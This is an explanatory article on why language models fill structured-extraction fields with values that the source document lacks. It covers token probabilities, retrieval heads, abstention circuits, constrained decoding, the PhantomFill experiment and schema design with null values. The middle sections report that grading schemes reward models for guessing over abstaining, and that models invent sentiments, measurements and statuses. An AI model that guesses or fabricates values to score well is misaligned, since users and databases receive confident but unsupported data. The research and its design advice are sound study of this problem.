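If a tool is repeatable, people can find many of its errors before those errors do any damage. Abeysooriya and colleagues imported all the gene names of animals, plants, fungi and protists from Ensembl, a genome database, into Excel, which converted 1,544 of about seven million entries into dates. Anyone with the same settings can expect the same names to change, so a laboratory can check its data against a list of those names.

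People can also trace such errors to a rule, then change the rule or avoid it. The committee that names human genes changed SEPT1 to SEPTIN1 and MARCH1 to MARCHF1, which Excel does not read as dates. In 2023 Microsoft announced a setting that turns off the date conversion, except while a macro is running. Xerox released an update that removed image-patch matching from its scanners. Kriesel had already published a page of numbers that owners could print and scan to test their machines.

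Someone still has to look for the errors a deterministic tool makes. The Xerox bug was eight years old when Kriesel found it. Scanning the plan twice on the 7535 would not have exposed it, because both scans would have contained the same wrong numbers. The share of papers with damaged gene names was 30.1% in 2014 and 31.4% in 2020, long after the first report of the problem.

Tests also catch only the kinds of error their writers have thought of. Excel stores dates as a count of days, so a damaged gene name can appear as a five-digit number. Abeysooriya and colleagues wrote a script that recognised these numbers and found them in about 16% of a sample of affected files. This helps explain why they found a higher share of affected papers than Ziemann and colleagues did.

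Testing is harder with a language model on a shared server. Suppose a developer changes the prompt and an invented citation disappears. The developer cannot tell from a single run whether the new prompt removed it or it would have disappeared anyway. Piccioli and colleagues suggest averaging over several judgments to reduce this noise. With routines that do not depend on the batch, one run of each prompt would be enough to tell for that document. The developer would still have no written rule to inspect or correct, and would have to test whether the new prompt had caused errors in other documents.

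## Why a language model supplies a value that the document lacks

Making a language model give the same output for the same input does not stop it from inventing values, because they come from how the model computes its probabilities and what it learned during training.

### A probability for every token

Before writing each token, the model computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

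*p*(*t*) = e<sup>*z*(*t*)</sup> / Σ<sub>*u*</sub> e<sup>*z*(*u*)</sup>

The softmax sum runs over the model's whole vocabulary. Since e raised to any power is positive, every token gets some probability, whether or not it appears in the document. The document influences the scores that determine these probabilities, but so does everything the model learned in training. A regular expression, by contrast, can return only spans of its input.

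The circumflex field of the sample angiography report shows how the two influences can compete. The report describes the artery without giving a measurement, which favours null. In the training data, a number usually follows the letters FFR, which favours a typical reading. Suppose that only four answers are in play and that the two influences add up, with these made-up scores:

| Answer | Score from the report | Score from training | Total | Probability |
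|---|---|---|---|---|
| null | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 58% |
| 0.92 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 21% |
| 0.89 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 13% |
| 0.85 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 8% |

At temperature 0, the program correctly picks null. At temperature 1, where it picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities, it would write a number in 42% of runs.

Now suppose the report also mentions that the doctor passed a pressure wire into the circumflex artery, and this detail lowers the report's support for null from 3.0 to 2.5. Null is still the most probable complete answer, at 46%, compared with 28% for 0.92. But the model writes one token at a time, and all three numbers begin with "0", so that token has their combined probability of 54%. At temperature 0, the program therefore appends "0" instead of null. The model can then no longer answer null, and its most probable continuation gives 0.92, an invented measurement.

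### Copying from the document and recalling from training

Researchers have partly located these two influences inside the network. A typical language model is a stack of layers, each with attention heads and a feed-forward network. An attention head weights every earlier token and passes on information from the tokens with the highest weights, so it can copy a number from the document into the answer. Many researchers think the feed-forward networks store facts from the model's training.

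Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the heads that copy. They hid a sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and asked a question that only the needle answers. In their definition, a head copies a token if the model writes a token from the needle at the moment when the head gives that same token its highest weight. The retrieval score of a head *h* is the share of the needle that it copies:

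retrieval score of *h* = |*g*<sub>*h*</sub> ∩ *k*| / |*k*|

Here *k* is the set of tokens in the needle, and *g*<sub>*h*</sub> is the set of tokens that the head copied. A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. The researchers averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. Only 3% to 6% of the heads scored above 0.1, and 45% to 73% scored zero.

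They then switched off retrieval heads. One needle was a sentence that gave eating a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day as the best thing to do in San Francisco. With some of the retrieval heads off, the model's answer included the sandwich but not the park. With all of them off, its answer was the Golden Gate Bridge, which was fluent and plausible but not in the text. Switching off the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, brought every model's test score below 50 out of 100. Switching off 50 random heads reduced scores much less. In a more realistic test, Mistral 7B answered questions about news articles too recent to be in its training data. Its F1 fell by between 9.2% and 23.1% without the retrieval heads and hardly changed without random ones.

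The models also sometimes failed with every head working. When a model returned the wrong passage, its retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong sentence. When it invented an answer, they attended mostly to the first token of the input, which carries little information. This suggests that the two errors can have different causes inside the network, even if the resulting database rows look equally plausible.

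*From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) still uses this score to detect retrieval heads, but Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* that it counts only literal copying and misses heads that find a relevant passage by its meaning. They ranked heads by how much attention the question's words give to the right passage. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off their top 32 heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely, while switching off the top 32 by the original score did far less harm. The two lists had only eight heads in common. To copy a value, a model must therefore first find the right place, and it can fail at either step.

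A model can also switch from copying to recall. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) took facts, such as that Elkhorn Ridge is in Antarctica, and wrote two kinds of sentence containing a false answer. A relevant sentence placed Elkhorn Ridge in the Americas "according to records", while an irrelevant one mentioned the Americas as a source of garden seeds. They averaged the network's internal states for each kind and subtracted one average from the other to get a vector *v*. Adding α*v* to the internal state at a chosen layer pushes the model towards recall if α is positive and towards copying if α is negative.

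Without intervention, the small model Gemma2-2B almost never gave the true answer when a relevant sentence contradicted it. A push towards recall, with strength α = 30, made it give the true answer in up to 66% of cases on one set of questions. A weaker push towards copying, with α = −3, made it copy the false answer from a vague sentence in up to 34% of cases. Farahani and colleagues conclude that copying is easier to induce, because it took a tenth of the strength, did less damage to the model's fluency and worked at more positions in the text. However, the push towards recall changed a larger share of answers.

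These experiments used models with one or two billion parameters, and the prompt told them to use their own knowledge if the text had no clear answer and never to write "don't know". The experiments therefore show models switching between the text and their own knowledge, but did not give them the option of returning null. Without any intervention, the models tended to answer from memory when a text mentioned a possible answer but didn't connect it to the question. This is relevant to extraction because a report that describes the circumflex artery without measuring it leaves a similar gap.

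Training can make a model rely more on the document. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, compared six models' answers to 839 questions about supplied texts and found fewer unsupported statements from the models that copied more. Six models are too few to show that copying was the reason, but the researchers also trained models to prefer copied text, using only 365 examples. When tested on passages that contradict common knowledge, the trained Llama 3.1 8B answered 92.6% of questions in line with the passage, against 68.1% for the best rival method. Training had changed its internal representation of the passage only a little, and its reliance on memory more. In terms of the table above, this extra training seems to have changed mainly the scores from training, and the scores from the report much less.

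### Why null is hard to produce

When the document lacks the value, the copying heads have no correct target to copy, and the model has to produce a null that usually appears nowhere in the document. A regular expression returns nothing when its pattern fails to match, but a language model always writes a next token, so it has to generate even an empty answer, and that answer has to score higher than every plausible value. Null also requires more evidence than a value does. A single line can establish that the FFR of one artery is 0.89, but only the whole report can establish that nobody measured the other.

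Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied this choice in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They used 1,000 questions from each of three collections. In SQuAD 2.0, the model reads a passage that may lack the answer. In MuSiQue, it must combine several documents, one of which may be missing. KUQ supplies no document and includes questions with no definite answer.

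For each question they measured a margin just before the model wrote its first token:

Δ = *z*(best answering token) − *z*(best abstaining token)

Abstaining tokens are those that begin phrases such as "Don't know" or "Insufficient evidence". All others count as answering. A margin of zero or more means the model leans towards answering. In the worked example, "0" would need a score of 3.68 to be as probable as the three numbers combined. The margin is therefore 3.68 − 4.0 = −0.32 for the original report and 3.68 − 3.5 = +0.18 for the one that mentions the pressure wire. The sign of the margin matched what the models then wrote in 97.6% of cases.

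On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable question had the higher margin about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The networks therefore contained information about whether an answer existed, but this information often did not bring the margin below zero for unanswerable questions.

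To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues split the margin into the contributions of individual attention heads and feed-forward networks. They attached an adjustable gate to each component and tuned the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. They then pushed all the gates towards open and, separately, towards closed, and a median of 5.2% resisted. Among the components with resistant gates, those that favour answering tended to sit in earlier layers than those that favour abstaining. Even when the model abstained, the contributions built up towards an answer through the first 80% of the layers and turned towards abstaining only after that. The researchers describe abstention as a late correction that is often too weak.

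The correction can be strengthened by multiplying the output of the abstaining components. With multipliers of up to three, the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but the share of answerable ones that they declined rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. In extraction, that would mean fewer false fills and more omissions. Even a multiplier of 1,000 did not eliminate the unsupported answers.

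Removing the components that favour answering switched 31.7% of cases from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% from answering to abstaining, although it should have made the model abstain more. Those components also seem to carry much of the information that distinguishes answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

A small classifier trained on the components' contributions used that information to decide correctly whether to answer in 81.4% of cases, 12.2 percentage points more than the sign of the margin did. It wrongly declined only 12.7% of the answerable questions. These results may not apply to extraction, because the study looked at phrases such as "Don't know" in ordinary prose, and a null in JSON is a different token in a different setting. A prompt that clearly defines null may raise its score, while a schema that requires a value for every field lowers it.

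### Errors from pretraining and rewards for guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces a model's readiness to answer to both main stages of its training.

The first stage, pretraining, teaches a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. They prove that this leads to errors even if the text contains none. The proof compares writing a statement with an easier task, judging whether a statement is valid. Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible but wrong ones. In a test of judgement, half the items come from the training text and half are random picks from *E*. Any language model can take this test if one counts a statement as accepted when the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. The rate at which the model writes errors then has a lower limit:

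error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all accepted statements and their actual share of the text.

Both kinds of misjudgement raise the error rate. If the model accepts a wrong statement, it writes that statement with a probability above 1/|*E*|. The statement makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, which explains the factor of 2. If the model rejects valid statements, it gives them too little probability. A well-calibrated model still gives the rejected statements as a group their proper share of probability. The valid ones among them can receive at most |*V*|/|*E*|, and the rest goes to wrong statements.

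Birthdays are the standard example of facts that a model cannot infer from a pattern. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate is at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because those appear many times. Invention is not inevitable, since a model that answers "I don't know" to everything never errs. But such a model predicts text poorly, so pretraining does not produce it.

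Later training could teach a model to abstain, and the second step of the argument explains why it often fails to. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a probability *p* of being right expects *p* points from guessing and zero from abstaining, so guessing is always at least as good. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. They propose a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, with the value of *t* stated in the question. Guessing then pays only if

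*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0, that is, if *p* > *t*.

With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, and a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

The pretraining argument applies only weakly to extraction. The result about birthdays assumes that the model must get the answer from its training, but an extraction prompt usually contains the answer. A model can copy a patient's FFR from the report even if that value never appeared in its training text. The general inequality also covers prompts, but right and wrong values are mostly easy to tell apart when the prompt includes the document, so the lower limit on errors is close to zero. The argument applies somewhat more strongly when the document lacks the value. A model that fills in a supplier's missing address from memory is in the same position as one asked for an obscure birthday.

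The grading argument carries over more directly, because a model rewarded for answering during training tends to answer in every task. The way the extraction is scored can strengthen or weaken this tendency. Suppose a model gives a 70% probability to the field being empty and 30% to the value being 0.92. Null is the better choice if the test counts a correct null as a correct answer. But a developer who picks a model by recall alone rewards guessing, because recall scores only the fields that have a value, so null can never earn a point and 0.92 is the better choice.

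The argument shows that such tests create an incentive to guess, but it does not measure the effect on training, so it is harder to say how much of the guessing comes from them. A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), includes an experiment that shows how the incentive affects developers' choice between methods. Four leading models answered each of 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This reduced the number of wrong answers for every model, but it also reduced accuracy, for example from 0.49 to 0.42 for GPT-5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safer method. When the questions included the amount of credit for abstaining, the method improved every model's score.

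### Strings that are hard to copy

A model can invent part of a value even when the whole value is in the document. Kalai and colleagues give an example in which the prompt contains everything needed. When asked how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model receives the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, not as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

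An error in a DNA sequence is harder to notice than a missing letter in a word, because any of four letters can appear at each position and the result is still a plausible sequence. Serdiukov, Dragvelis and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Verified Extraction of the Research Data Using LLM*, tested nine models on DNA probes, short sequences that laboratories use to detect matching DNA. They used ten real articles and an artificial one with 100 probes, some written in awkward ways.

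Most of the wrong sequences were distorted copies of real probes, in which the models had substituted letters, dropped them or misread a repeated block. Entirely new sequences were comparatively rare. Substituting a letter invents part of the value, while dropping one is an error in copying the right passage. All the models had trouble with lowercase sequences and with shorthand for repeats, such as (NNN)x, which they often expanded wrongly. The DeepSeek models found more of the real probes than GPT-4o but also fabricated more sequences. Converting the PDF files into cleaner text lowered the hallucination rate, which fits the idea that a clear source is easier to copy.

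More reasoning had helped with counting letters, but it did not help with extraction. With more "thinking tokens", the text that a model writes before its answer, the share of correct extractions fell and the hallucination rate did not change significantly. The hallucination result is based on very few independent data points, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible.

In a larger run, a program checked about 1,500 extracted sequences and kept only 208. All but two of the rejected sequences failed the early checks for format and permitted characters. Serdiukov and colleagues infer that models write either correct sequences or complete nonsense, but a nearly correct sequence can also fail those checks. The inference contradicts their own finding about distorted copies. They also report that they could often match the rejected strings to real probes, as one would expect of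 damaged copies.

### Newer and larger models

If nobody took a measurement, a better model cannot find it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* notes that some questions have no available answer, however large the model, but that a model can still abstain. Models therefore have to improve on empty fields by returning null more reliably, and on difficult strings by copying them more accurately.

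Size helps a model recognise that an answer is missing, though unevenly. Within each family that Nguyen and colleagues tested, the larger model was generally better at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. They also tested two bigger models on SelfAware, a collection they had not used to train their classifier. Judged by the sign of the margin, Gemma 3 rose from 63.7% correct decisions at 4 billion parameters to 74.7% at 27 billion. The largest Qwen 3.5 model did no better than the smallest, with 63.9% at 4 billion, 54.4% at 9 billion and 62.0% at 35 billion.

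Much stronger models still guess too readily when they answer from memory. One part of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions with a stated scoring rule, under which abstaining would earn 75% of the credit for a right answer. This rule creates the same incentive as giving one point for a right answer, zero for an abstention and minus three for an error. All four models scored below zero on that scale, so more than a quarter of the answers each gave must have been wrong, and each would have scored higher by always abstaining. These were leading models in late 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. According to the article, hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models. Because the questions came without a document, the result is evidence of a tendency to guess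 and does not give an error rate for extraction.

Long and colleagues compared models of very different sizes more directly by telling them to answer from a supplied text. They used two automatic measures to score how well the text supported the answers. Mistral 7B averaged 77.6 out of 100, and DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, averaged 71.9. When they instead made DeepSeek-V3 select sentences from the text and put them in order, its score rose to 91.0. In this test, telling the model to copy affected the score far more than model size did.

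## How the output format can force an answer

Whether a model returns null also depends on the output format. If the schema requires a value for every field, the model has no valid way to report a missing one, even when null is by far the most probable answer.

### Constrained decoding

A prompt can ask for JSON, but the model may still leave out a bracket or add a sentence of explanation, and then the next program cannot read the output. Constrained decoding prevents this by blocking every token that would break the format:

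1. Before the model starts, a program translates the schema into a grammar, which specifies what may follow any piece of output.
2. The model computes a probability for every token, as usual.
3. The program sets the probability of every token that the grammar forbids at this point to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one again, and picks a token.
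5. It appends the token and goes back to step 2 until the JSON is complete.

If *A* is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability of a token *t* is

*p*′(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / Σ<sub>*u* in *A*</sub> *p*(*u*) if *t* is in *A*, and 0 otherwise.

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call the sum in the denominator the feasible mass. If the feasible mass is 1, the model would have followed the format anyway and the constraint changes nothing. The smaller it is, the more the constraint distorts the model's probabilities.

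Suppose the schema for the sample angiography report has another field, the patient's smoking status, with the fixed list "never", "former" and "current". The report doesn't mention smoking. With made-up probabilities, and treating each answer as one token, the constraint has this effect:

| Answer | Model's probability | After blocking "not stated" |
|---|---|---|
| not stated | 0.90 | 0 |
| never | 0.06 | 0.60 |
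| former | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| current | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The smoking statuses that the format allows have a total probability, or feasible mass, of 0.10. Dividing each status's probability by 0.10 makes them sum to 1, so the program has to output a status. At temperature 0 it writes "never", an invented value that had a probability of 6% before the division. The database row doesn't record that the model gave 90% probability to outputs the format excludes.

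Because the program blocks one token at a time, it can also return an allowed answer that the model gave almost no probability. The treatment field allows medication, stent or surgery, and the report ends with "review in six months". Suppose the model gives 50% to "surveillance", which is not on the list, 45% to medication, 4% to stent and 1% to surgery. If "surveillance" and "surgery" both begin with the token "sur", that token has a probability of 51%. The grammar allows "sur", so the program picks it, then has to block "veillance" and completes the word as "surgery". If the program had compared whole answers, it would have chosen medication. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) describe this problem in *The Format Tax* and note that sampling exactly from the model's probabilities for whole valid outputs is intractable, so the available corrections are approximate.

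OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* promises that the model will not omit a required key or return a value outside a fixed list. The model therefore can't return "surveillance" as a treatment if the list doesn't include it, but it can still return "never" for smoking status when nobody recorded whether the patient smoked. Google Cloud's *Structured output* warns that if a prompt lacks the necessary context, the model answers mainly from its training data.

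### The PhantomFill experiment

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, published in July, measured how often models invent values under different formats. The main test used 40 made-up social-media posts with counts of likes and replies (12,400 and 870, for example) but without the text of any reply. Each model had to describe how people had reacted, which nobody could know from the input. The post and the question stayed the same, and only the format changed:

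- **Prose:** two to four sentences.
- **JSON with an escape value:** the model could enter "insufficient_evidence" in a fixed-list field and null in any other.
- **JSON with required fields:** a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative reaction, with no option to leave any of them empty.

The thirteen models were nine open-weight ones with 0.8 to 26 billion parameters and four commercial ones. Each ran 40 times per format, except that Claude Opus 4.8 ran 53 times in each JSON format. A program checked the JSON for concrete values, and a language model judged the prose. The table gives the percentage of trials with invented content, starting with the models that invented least when they had an escape value:

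| Model | Prose | JSON with escape value | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 |
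| Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3.5 2B (each) | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The effect of the format is clearest in GPT-5.5, which invented a reaction once in 40 trials in prose, never when it had an escape value, and every time when the fields were required. Most of the open models already invented reactions in prose, so requiring the fields made little difference to them. Even with the escape value, six of the nine invented something in every trial, and only Gemma 4 26B did better than in prose.

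Haiku invented no values in the 40 trials with required fields, but it never completed the form. Each time, it wrote a prose explanation of why it could not. Opus broke the format in 39 of its 53 trials. Such a refusal crashes the program that reads the output, so someone will notice it, whereas a made-up sentiment of "mixed" enters the database without an error. GPT-5.5 with the escape value was the only combination with no invented values and no broken output.

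In these runs, the schema was only part of the prompt and no tokens were blocked. Haiku and Opus could therefore break the schema, and GPT-5.5 filled in the required fields because it followed an instruction. Usman repeated the test on five of the open models with constrained decoding. They invented values in 98% to 100% of trials without an escape value and in 100% with one. In about 200 trials with the escape value, the models never used it for the sentiment, the themes or the reaction. They used it 12 times for a fourth field, how controversial the post was, while still filling in the other three. The decoder allowed the escape value, so these models must have given it too low a probability.

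A second test used 20 made-up support tickets in which the customer's call had not been transcribed. GPT-5.5 again invented nothing in prose or with an escape value, and something in every ticket with required fields. The kind of field mattered a great deal:

| Required field | Tickets with an invented value |
|---|---|
| Customer's sentiment (fixed list) | 20 of 20 |
| Main complaints (list with a minimum length) | 3 of 20 |
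| Representative quote (free text) | 0 of 20 |

GPT-5.5 could write "no quote available" in the free-text field. The fixed list had no such option, so the model inferred from a high priority and three earlier contacts that the customer was "frustrated". These counts contradict the paper's abstract, which describes the model as quoting customers it never heard.

The three Claude models invented nothing about the customers in any format. With required fields, Haiku and Sonnet always refused in prose, while Opus returned JSON of its own design with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason. Sonnet had invented reactions to the social-media posts in 90% of trials with the same kind of schema, so a good result on one type of document does not carry over to another.

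Control inputs that contained the answer show that the models were not simply refusing everything. When the tickets included the transcript, all four commercial models filled in every field correctly in 20 of 20 cases. The control posts had three replies that agreed with each other, and the judge found no invented reactions in the prose answers to them.

Usman also tried telling the models not to infer sentiment. In an earlier version of the prose task, this instruction had cut inventions from 39% to 4%. With required fields, it made no difference for GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B or either Gemma model. Phi-4's invention rate fell from 100% to 0% because it returned null everywhere, and Opus avoided inventing values with or without the instruction. Each model had only 10 trials. Ten inventions in ten trials are compatible with a true rate as low as 72%, so the instruction may have had a modest effect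 that the test missed.

The experiment has other limits. One independent researcher ran it, using English inputs generated from templates. Most of the fields require a judgement about mood or opinion, and a model may be more likely to guess a mood than an invoice number or a blood pressure. The commercial models ran through the vendors' command-line programs, which may add hidden instructions. Usman argues that these could only have reduced the effect, but an instruction to complete every task could just as well have increased it. The result for GPT-5.5 is too large and consistent to be chance, but no one yet knows how often the same thing happens with dates and amounts in real documents.

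### Do constraints reduce accuracy when there is an answer?

Several studies found that, on questions that do have an answer, models are less accurate when they have to reply in JSON. There is an older dispute among researchers about whether the prompt or the blocking of tokens causes this.

Reddy and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to constrained decoding, which blocks tokens that would break the required format. They gave six models 500 mathematics problems with a plain prompt, with a prompt that described the JSON format, and with that second prompt plus constrained decoding. Qwen2.5 14B solved 76.0% of the problems with the plain prompt, 70.8% with the format described, and 47.6% with constrained decoding. Across the six models, describing the format lowered accuracy by at most 5.2 percentage points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by a further 9.4 to 27.6 points.

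Lee and colleagues found the opposite in six open models tested on mathematics, science and logic. Asking for a format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered them by only 1.6 more. The scores of three recent commercial models fell little or not at all when the prompt asked for a format without enforcing it.

An example from Reddy and colleagues suggests one reason for the difference. A model had to solve 3(2*x* − 1) = 81 and give its output in a single field, "answer". With constrained decoding, it wrote 27, which is the value of 2*x* − 1. The format left it no room to finish solving for *x*, which is 14. When the model wrote an unconstrained draft first and could refer to it while producing the JSON, it answered correctly. Drafting first raised average accuracy from 32.9% to 43.5% across six models and four collections of problems. Lee and colleagues also recovered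 most of the lost accuracy by letting models work freely before formatting the answer.

Extraction usually needs less reasoning, and the effects on it look smaller. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on questions about Wikipedia passages, scanned documents and meeting transcripts, all supplied as text. On the Wikipedia passages, most models returned valid JSON more than 95% of the time, but the best model got 83.0% of values right. In one valid but wrong answer, a target market of "15 to 35 years" became "25 to 35".

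They also compared a schema in the prompt with an enforced schema, using three models and 115 meeting transcripts. Because invalid JSON scores zero, the last column below divides the share of correct values by the share of valid outputs:

| Model | Correct values, prompt → enforced | Valid JSON | Correct values among valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.7% → 27.0% | 86.0% → 95.6% | 27.6% → 28.2% |
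| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 19.0% → 21.2% | 77.3% → 86.9% | 24.6% → 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.0% → 17.3% | 86.9% → 80.8% | 20.7% → 21.4% |

Enforcement mainly changed how many outputs were readable and barely affected the values in them. The scores are low partly because a correct value in the wrong position in a list counts as wrong.

Results for small models vary more. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested five models with up to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, including a receipt and a business card. Constraints raised the content score of Llama 3.2 1B from 0.77 to as much as 0.99. On the receipt, two other models wrote prices as text, such as "$4.98", until the constraint made them write numbers. But in *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had Qwen2.5 1.5B turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries, and enforcing the schema cut the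 share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. All the entries were valid with and without enforcement. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

### How the findings fit together

A proof in Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, a re-examination of the dispute from October, explains much of this. Suppose the prompt, the expected format and any reasoning before the answer stay the same, and the grammar allows the correct answer. Each token of that answer then keeps its probability or gains some, because the program divides by a sum that is at most 1. For the whole answer,

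*p*′(correct answer) = *p*(correct answer) / (*Z*<sub>1</sub> × *Z*<sub>2</sub> × … × *Z*<sub>*T*</sub>) ≥ *p*(correct answer),

where *Z*<sub>*i*</sub> is the feasible mass at the *i*th of the answer's *T* tokens. In tests on open models, constrained decoding did as well as free generation or better when the prompt and format matched. Some of the gain came from constraints that gave away facts about the answer, such as its number of letters.

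Nguyen, Silva and colleagues point out that the proof does not apply if the grammar excludes the correct answer. In the smoking example, the probability of "not stated" is at least 0.90 if the list includes it and zero if the list leaves it out. The required fields in PhantomFill also have no option for a missing value, whereas every question in the Structured Output Benchmark has an answer in the source. The huge effect in PhantomFill is therefore compatible with the small effects in the Structured Output Benchmark.

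Other losses come from changes that accompany the constraint. A format with only an answer field blocks invalid tokens, but it also leaves no room for written reasoning. In Ray's calendar test, the format allowed the correct entry, so by the proof, blocking invalid tokens cannot alone explain the loss. Something else must have differed, perhaps the prompt wording, field order or spacing, but the test does not isolate it.

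An output format can make a model less likely to give the right answer even when the format allows it. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Janghoon Lee (2026) asked three small Qwen3 models to choose a software tool for a request, or answer "None" if no tool was suitable. When restricted to a list that included "None", the models correctly answered "None" less often than in free generation in four of six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 points. They chose the right tool more often in all six.

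This doesn't contradict the proof, because the proof concerns one exact string, and an unconstrained answer can decline in many ways. Suppose a model gives 20% to "None", 50% to sentences such as "The answer is None" and 30% to the names of tools. Without a constraint, it declines 70% of the time. If a constraint rules out the sentences, that falls to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.30) = 40%. An escape value in unfamiliar wording could lose probability in the same way. This is one possible explanation of the result, but the study did not test it directly.

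The proof also offers little assurance for a model that rarely outputs null even without the constraint. If the constraint allows both null and the invented values, it leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. The five open models that did not use the escape value under constrained decoding are an example.

### Designing a schema that allows null

A schema should let the model report that any value is missing. The following changes do that for three kinds of field:

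| Field | Forces a value | Allows a missing value |
|---|---|---|
| FFR, circumflex | number | number or null |
| Smoking status | never, former, current | never, former, current, not stated |
| Complications | list with at least one entry | list that may be empty |

Google Cloud recommends making fields nullable to reduce hallucinations. A field can be both required and nullable, so its key must appear but its value may be null. In Google Cloud's example, a weekly forecast omits the wind speed for three days. Wind speed is required and nullable, and the sample output has null for those days. Humidity is nullable but not required, and the sample output omits the key when the forecast gives no humidity. An explicit null is easier to check than a missing key, because it distinguishes an empty answer from a field that the model skipped.

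**Every fixed list needs an escape value.** When OpenAI introduced its enforced schemas in 2024, developers had to mark every key as required, as the software developer Simon Willison noted. The workaround was to allow null as a type. A question on OpenAI's developer forum, *Clarity on "Optional" Parameters in Structured Outputs*, quotes an example from the documentation in which a temperature unit may be text or null, but the fixed list contains only "F" and "C". Under the JSON Schema standard, a value must satisfy both rules, so null is invalid unless the list also includes it.

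**Minimum counts and defaults are best avoided.** If a list must have at least one complication, the model has to invent one when the source has none. Default values cause a similar problem. The prompt for *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extraction from images, tells models to fill a missing required text field with "#". For a fixed list with no default in the schema, they must use the first listed value. A "#" is easy to spot later, but with the smoking list above, every patient without a recorded status would be entered as "never".

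If a field requires a calculation or a comparison of several passages, the model can write a free-form draft before filling in the schema. The schema still needs an escape value, such as "not stated". Without one, a correct "smoking not mentioned" in the draft will still become "never" in the output.

**Developers can test whether the chosen model uses the escape value.** They run it on documents of the intended type that are known to lack the value and count how many get one anyway. A second set of documents that do contain the value shows whether the model now returns null too often. With no false fills in 40 documents, the true rate could still be as high as about 9%, by the 95% interval that Usman uses. Getting that upper limit below 1% takes about 380 documents without a false fill. Sonnet's results differed between posts and tickets, which is a reason to repeat the test for each type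 of document. A new model or schema also needs a new test.

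## When the model also reads the page

A schema that allows null helps only if the extraction tool receives accurate text. A scanned page is an image, so a program has to turn it into text first, a step called optical character recognition (OCR).

Suppose the sample angiography report arrives as a fax with a smudge across the circumflex line, and the program transcribes the line as "Circumflex artery: slight irregularities, FFR 0.92". A regular expression will return 0.92. A source check, which looks for the returned value in the text, will pass because the transcribed text contains the invented measurement. Only comparing the transcription with the image can reveal the error.

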